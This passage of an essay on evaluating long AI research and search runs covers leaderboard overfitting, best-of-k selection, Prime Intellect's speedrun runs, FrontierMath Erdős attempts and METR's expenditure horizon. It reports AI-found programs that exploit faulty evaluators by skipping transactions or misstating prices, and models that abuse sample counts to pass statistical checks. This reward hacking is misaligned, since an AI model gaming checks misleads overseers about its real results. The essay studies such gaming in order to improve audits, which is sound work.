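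The Reality Check treats the list of candidates as fixed. In a search run, earlier scores influence which candidates the agent writes later, so different questions would have led to a different list. Exact scores also reveal something about the answers. If someone submits 200 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best set scores about 54%. A question-by-question majority vote among the hundred or so sets that scored above 50% scores about 60% on the same test, though it would still score 50% on new questions. A search can therefore overfit more than best-of-k selection alone would allow, and a long EVIL run might improve its validation score in this way.

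Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this attack in 2015 and proposed the Ladder, a defence for contest leaderboards. It stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it publishes the old score again, so the submitter can't tell whether the attempt was slightly better or much worse. With n questions and k submissions, the published score differs from the true score of the best submission so far by at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even when each submission depends on earlier replies.

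This bound depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly over a long run. But for 1,000 questions and 200 submissions the expression is 0.23, before any constant factor, so the guarantee is of little use for test sets of this size. The Ladder also withholds the detailed feedback that helped sequential attempts most in Yen and colleagues' experiments. That feedback can come from different questions, as in Hu and Tang's main study, where the model saw examples of its failures from a separate pool that the loop never used for scoring.

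### Faults that a second measurement repeats

New data and repeated runs remove lucky errors, but a fault in the evaluator gives the same candidate the same undeserved score every time. The clearest example is the transaction-scheduling exploit. A program's score in that task is 1,000,000/(1 + T), where T is the total time its schedules take for three workloads of 100 transactions each. The evaluator checked that the listed transactions were in a valid order, but not that the list was complete. AdaEvolve's exploit placed only 3 of the 300 transactions, which gave it a T of 46 and a score of 21,277, about five times the best from independent sampling. The best program that scheduled all 300 had a T of 227 and scored 4,386.

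Oved and colleagues scored each run's best program again, because the workloads are random and a single score could be high by luck. The exploit still scored well, because skipping transactions works on any workload.

For their comparison by tokens, Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted the scheduled transactions. They credited each run only with its best complete schedule and applied the same rule to independent sampling. AdaEvolve's ratio to independent sampling fell from 5.06 to 1.02 and OpenEvolve's from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04. The audit took little work because a program needed checking only if it would have become the run's new best, which happened about six times in 200 iterations.

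They found faults in the evaluators of three of the five tasks:

| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Schedules that leave out transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that deliver no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | Plans that misstate their own price | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | Programs that serve 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
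| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

The misstated prices were especially hard to find because Cloudcast's simulator calculates a plan's cost from network data that the program itself submits. A plan with misstated prices can deliver all the data and still be scored at a fraction of its true cost, so Oved and colleagues had to compare the submitted network with the real one.

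More draws make finding such an exploit more likely. A single AdaEvolve run had a 5% chance of finding the transaction-scheduling exploit, but the exploit scores so high that it wins whenever any run in a study finds it. The largest favorable error from noise grows much more slowly, from an average of 2.51 standard deviations with 100 draws to 3.24 with 1,000. A larger search therefore needs a more careful audit, even if its measurements are very precise.

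Selection also spreads an exploit within a run. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the exploit, so replacing the winner with the runner-up would not have helped.

A score five times higher than any other is suspicious, but most exploits are less obvious. OpenEvolve's best scheduler skipped about 45 of the 300 transactions and scored only 13% more than the best complete schedule. The misstated price on Cloudcast raised EvoX's ratio from 1.05 to 1.08, which looks like an ordinary improvement. To catch such cases, an evaluator should check the whole output before it assigns a score, as the ones for circle packing and Heilbronn triangles do.

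## What published long runs report

Few readers can repeat a search that ran for eight days on eight graphics cards, so they have to judge it by what the researchers disclose, above all how they decided that a result counted as a record, how many runs they started and when they stopped each one.

### 153 runs on one training script

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports the largest public set of long runs, with 153 runs by 18 language models on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun. In this task, an agent has to train a model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. Each agent had eight H200 chips, a training script and a rulebook, but no internet access. The starting script needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps and Claude Opus 5 to 2,920.

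Fable closed 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record, but the baseline figure comes from Prime Intellect's check and the human record from the public leaderboard. The leaderboard had accepted the baseline recipe at 3,250 steps, while Prime Intellect's check required 3,290. If the human recipe also needed 40 more steps to pass Prime Intellect's check, Fable would have closed 87% of the gap.

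To claim a record, an agent has to train its recipe eight times, and the average loss has to be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand times. A normal variable falls 3.09 standard errors below its mean with that probability, which gives the standard deviation of a single training run:

$$\sigma \approx \frac{(3.28 - 3.27859)\sqrt{8}}{3.09} \approx 0.0013.$$

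Without the eight runs, the margin would be very weak evidence of improvement. If an agent trained one unchanged recipe 100 times, and its true average loss was exactly 3.28, about 14 of the runs would finish below 3.27859, and the expected lowest loss would be about 3.2768. An agent that could submit its best single run would therefore have a "record" without changing the recipe.

The eight random seeds are also fixed, and the agent can't change them. Prime Intellect added such restrictions because models in earlier experiments had abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. With fixed seeds, repeating a failed claim gives nearly the same eight losses again, so persistence alone doesn't help. (The one-in-a-thousand risk still applies to each new recipe, not to the whole run.)

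A smaller drawback of fixed seeds is that an agent that makes many claims can end up with changes that suit those seeds. The average of eight runs has a standard error of about 0.00046, a third of the margin. Training each final recipe on eight new seeds would show how much of the improvement depends on the original ones.

Agents can also save compute by comparing recipes on the same seed. The difference between two single runs on different seeds has a standard deviation of about 0.0018, which would hide most small improvements. On the same seed, much of the noise affects both recipes equally and cancels. If the two losses had a correlation of 0.9, one such pair would be as informative as ten pairs on different seeds. Rerunning the same recipe on the same seed still gives a slightly different loss, because the chips don't calculate in the same order each time. This variation was deliberately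 left out of the rulebook, but agents discovered it in 42 runs, and several rebuilt their tests around it.

In 62 of about 100 runs, agents measured the noise instead of relying on the rulebook's figure, which was slightly too high. These runs cluster near the top of the results. Prime Intellect sees good handling of noise as one reason for the gap between models. This is plausible, but stronger models may also do more of everything else a good researcher does.

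### Three starts and one long run

For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs, compared them after about 24 hours and continued only the most promising one. It did this to save compute and discloses it clearly. The published ranking is therefore a best-of-k comparison between models, which affects how much readers can conclude from it.

Two runs of the same model and harness were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If that is the average difference and the results are roughly normal, single runs have a standard deviation of 48 steps. The best of three runs would then average 41 steps ahead of the average run, and the best of eight would average 68 steps ahead. A model's best run out of eight would therefore beat an equally good model's best run out of three by about 27 steps on average.

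At 24 hours, Fable led Opus 5 by 35 steps, with 3,010 against 3,045. Two identical models with three runs each would differ by at least this much about half the time. The larger gaps are harder to explain by luck. Fable's lead over GPT-5.5, which was at 3,234 steps, was 224 steps, more than four standard deviations of the difference between two best-of-three results. The broad tiers are therefore credible, but the order of models with similar results often isn't.

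Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with Prime Intellect's Prime Agent and 2,974 with Kimi Code. Two runs with the same harness usually differ by more than that, so the gap isn't good evidence that one harness is better.

Prime Intellect also compares each model's best final run after the same time, number of experiments or number of output tokens. Fable and Opus 5 lead on all three. But these comparisons don't equalize the number of runs from which Prime Intellect selected each model's best.

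The long runs also allow a rough test of search progress. Suppose Prime Intellect had started three runs per model and then, instead of continuing the best one, had spent the remaining days on fresh one-day runs. With a standard deviation of 48 steps, the expected best of all these one-day runs would be as follows:

| Model | Best after 24 hours | Final best | Length of the final run, days | Expected best from one-day runs |
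|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 2,975 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 3,030 |
| Kimi K3, Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 3,105 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 | 3,110 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 3,165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 3,130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 | 3,085 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 | 3,110 |

Fable's final result is about 250 steps better than expected from restarting every day, a gap of five standard deviations of a single run. Starting more than three runs would barely change this gap. For Sonnet 5, continuing a run was no better than restarting. These are the eight best results, so they overrepresent runs that kept improving, but selection among 153 runs can't plausibly account for Fable's lead.

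This is good evidence of search progress, in the sense that later days of the run were worth more than the same number of days spent on fresh runs. Some of that advantage comes from not repeating the first day's setup, and some from the training script, which keeps every useful change, so the calculation can't show how much the agent learned.

The traces give some indication of whether gains came from progress or selection. Because the rest of the recipe had changed, Opus 5 returned to a setting it had already tuned and reached a new record with it. Kimi K3 removed two components behind its previous record after a new normalization method made them unnecessary. Fable began to test pairs of changes that were harmful individually but useful together, and one late return to an old idea saved 31 steps. Weaker models often dropped an idea after a single bad run or after a crash they had caused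 themselves. Grok 4.5 lost a useful normalization method twice this way.

These decisions depend on earlier results, so they look more like learning than blind trials. But they are examples chosen from a very large set of logs, and Prime Intellect didn't run a version in which the agents lost their notes. Almost every model also found the same winning ideas, all similar to methods in the literature, so the agents probably drew most of their ideas from general knowledge and used the experiments to help combine them.

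### One attempt each, or all attempts

A program can check a mathematical proof without measurement noise, but the number of attempts matters just as much. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can verify.

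In the official run, each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets or a different agent setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five:

| Problem | Attempts that solved it | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
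| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an official score of 3%. Five solved problems out of 68 would be 7%, but the announcement keeps that figure separate and repeats that it is not a benchmark score. Reaching 7% took over $220,000 of compute, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run, or $10,000 per solved problem.

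Larger budgets seem to have mattered more here than additional attempts. All ten solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, and all four solutions to the other three problems cost more. Repeating the official run with the same limit might well have produced the same two solutions. A proper test would vary the budget and the number of attempts separately, as Adamczewski and Bloom propose.

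The extra attempts help show whether Astra's two official successes were luck, which the official run leaves open. If Astra and one of the other models were equally good, and only one of them solved each problem, Astra would solve both about one time in four. Astra then solved the same two problems in all eight of its further attempts, while the other four models had failed in all eight of theirs. If all 16 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, eight successes would be split this way about once in 13,000 times. Astra's setup varied, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but its two official successes were clearly not lucky guesses.

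Failures are less informative about single problems. Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures, two to five on each, and none succeeded. If all these attempts had the same chance of success, it was probably below 2%. But if Astra could solve a problem one time in three, it would still fail three attempts in a row 30% of the time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, including 12 that Astra had not solved in any of the attempts above.

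The official run also contained an accounting error. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated Astra's spending at an older model's prices. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, so attempts that seemed to stop at $300 had cost $545 to $572. Astra also disproved problem 1 in this run for $405, which the software had recorded as less than $300. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost from the token counts and removed this solution from the official score.

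The correction isn't perfect, because Astra could see its remaining budget during the run. When it had actually spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and it may have paced its work accordingly. By the same arithmetic, the official run cost about $37,000 at Astra's real prices, not $20,000. People outside Epoch AI would not have noticed either problem from the score alone.

Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions without a list of failed attempts as "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's August 2026 announcement of ten mathematical results from Astra is an example. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged the company had tried other major problems without success, but that OpenAI did not disclose how many or what the failures had cost. Readers therefore can't tell whether Astra solves half of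 such problems or one in a hundred, though the omission doesn't make the proofs less valid.

### Comparing agents with people by budget

Best-of-k comparisons with people need a total time budget for both sides. *RE-Bench* (2024), by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, was an early example, with seven research engineering tasks and 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. A total budget could cover one long attempt or several shorter ones, and only the best one counted. The agents of the time scored higher than people with two hours per task, but lower with eight hours or more.

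People seem to have used extra time better than the agents did, but each human attempt lasted only eight hours. Any larger human budget therefore combines several attempts, mostly by different people. Picking the best of four experts also selects for talent, whereas four agent runs all use the same model. The human lead beyond eight hours is in best-of-k performance, so it doesn't show that one person would have kept improving for 32 hours.

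In July 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, proposed the *expenditure horizon*, a measure based on money instead of time. It is the budget at which an agent and a person improve something by the same amount. If the agent's returns diminish faster than the person's, the agent gives better value below that budget and the person gives better value above it.

Suppose a person needs c dollars for each 1% improvement, and an agent achieves an improvement of g(x) percent for x dollars. The horizon H is the point where the two curves cross:

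$$g(H) = \frac{H}{c}.$$

If the agent has levelled off at a G percent improvement, this simplifies to H = cG. METR estimated c at $2,500 for the original nanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to reduce training time, assuming 16 hours of work at $150 an hour. An agent that has levelled off at a 1% improvement therefore has an expenditure horizon of $2,500.

For the agents' curves, METR ran each of six models once, for up to five days and $10,000, including the cost of the chips. The starting script took about 86 seconds to train its model. The agents could repeat measurements as often as they liked, and METR told them to confirm promising solutions with eight runs. Afterwards, METR reran every solution that an agent claimed was progress, along with the top three for every $500 spent, at least 40 times each.

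The second measurement changed the results considerably. The original curves of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rose as usual, but their final scripts were no faster than the baseline when remeasured, so their expenditure horizon is zero. For the other four models, it ranges from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 has a higher horizon than GPT-5.5, and their remeasured final scripts were about 1.5% and 1% faster than the baseline, respectively.

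The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are cheaper, the curves cross after one of the agent's first small improvements, and GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead. If people are more expensive, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is beyond the $10,000 limit of its run, so METR presumably assumes the curve stays flat.

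The human figures also leave out some of the effort behind the records. METR interviewed two successful contributors about six records, which took 142 hours and improved the training time by 9.8% in total. One contributor had spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. METR doesn't count this time, or the time of people who tried and never set a record. It acknowledges that it is probably underestimating human effort, and a higher estimate would raise the agents' horizons.

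An expenditure horizon doesn't show whether an agent learned or just made more attempts, and METR doesn't claim that it does. An agent that samples independently also has a curve of best result against cost, and that curve crosses the human line somewhere. METR finds that the newer models' improvements grew roughly with the logarithm of expenditure, but independent sampling can produce the same shape. To measure progress, METR would need a second curve from the same model, run without its history but with the same starting script and budget.

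With only one run per model, it is also hard to say whether Opus 4.8 is better than GPT-5.5 at this task. The error bands in METR's charts cover noise in the timing of each script, but not the chance that another run would have found different improvements. The difference between the two final scripts is about half a percent.

METR asks why an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget can't be run twice for twice the improvement. Its explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvements, much as someone without a ladder can pick only the lower apples, so a second run finds little that the first didn't. This explains a plateau equally well whether the agent learns during the run or guesses.

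The expenditure horizon is better suited to measuring real gain, though not every faster script is useful. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedups and about 50% of GPT-5.5's were worth adopting. For example, he rejected a change that froze part of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Such a change can produce a speedup every time it is measured and still be useless for training other models.

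Without a check for prior knowledge, a steep curve may also show only that an agent is recalling other people's solutions. In runs from a much older script, METR found that Opus 4.7 recognized the speedrun and named later human improvements before applying them. The main runs started from a March 2026 script, and METR checked that none of the six models showed knowledge of later records.

Selection bias is less of a problem when even the best result is poor. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a machine-learning method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best efforts of recent frontier models achieved 15% of the human method's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The typical effort can't have done better than the best, so choosing the best strengthens this negative result.

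### What a log has to contain

To let others check a claim of progress, authors need to publish more than the winning candidate and a chart of the running best. The following records are enough for most of the tests in this area:

| Record | What it allows others to check |
|---|---|
| Every run started, and why it ended | How many runs the authors chose from |
| Every draw, including crashes and rejected candidates, with its code | What best-of-k selection would produce, and whether a candidate exploits the evaluator |
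| Every measurement separately, with its random seed | How much of a gain could be noise |
| The order of the draws, and what the agent saw before each one | Whether later draws are better, and which results could have influenced them |
| Tokens and chip time for each draw, with the model's name | Comparisons at equal cost |
| The stopping rule, and any change to the harness during the run | Whether the timing of the best result means anything |

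Keeping these records takes few resources compared with the search itself. Prime Intellect published the agents' notes, scripts and settings from its earlier speedrun experiment, along with about 10,000 run logs. For the 153 later runs, it released the traces and a ledger of every run. Each attempt to claim a record also leaves a file with the exact source code and all eight losses. Readers can therefore count how many runs each model had and redo the rough calculations above with the real numbers.

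Reports need to describe failed attempts in as much detail as successful ones. Adamczewski and Bloom's counts for the Erdős experiments exclude attempts that ended because of infrastructure failures. That is reasonable if the failures had nothing to do with the agent's work. But if hard problems lead to longer attempts, and longer attempts crash more often, excluding the crashed attempts makes the success rate look too high. Readers could tell which case applies from a log of the time and cause of each failure.

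Reports should state resource use in physical units, such as tokens, as well as in dollars. Epoch AI could correct its pricing error only because it had kept the token counts. If it had kept only the dollar figures, it would have had to repeat the whole run or publish a score for the wrong budget.

The stopping rule is the easiest part to omit, because researchers usually know why they stopped and the chart looks complete without it. Prime Intellect's final runs lasted between 0.6 and 8.7 days. It also changed its restart rules and its method of detecting finished runs along the way, and generally counted failures to continue as the model's failures. METR's harness urged agents to go on until they reached a large token limit, because agents often declared themselves finished too early. An early end can therefore mean that the agent gave up, that the machine failed, or that a person saw no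 further promise in the run. The scores look the same in all three cases, so researchers have to write down the stopping rule before the run starts and record why the run ended.
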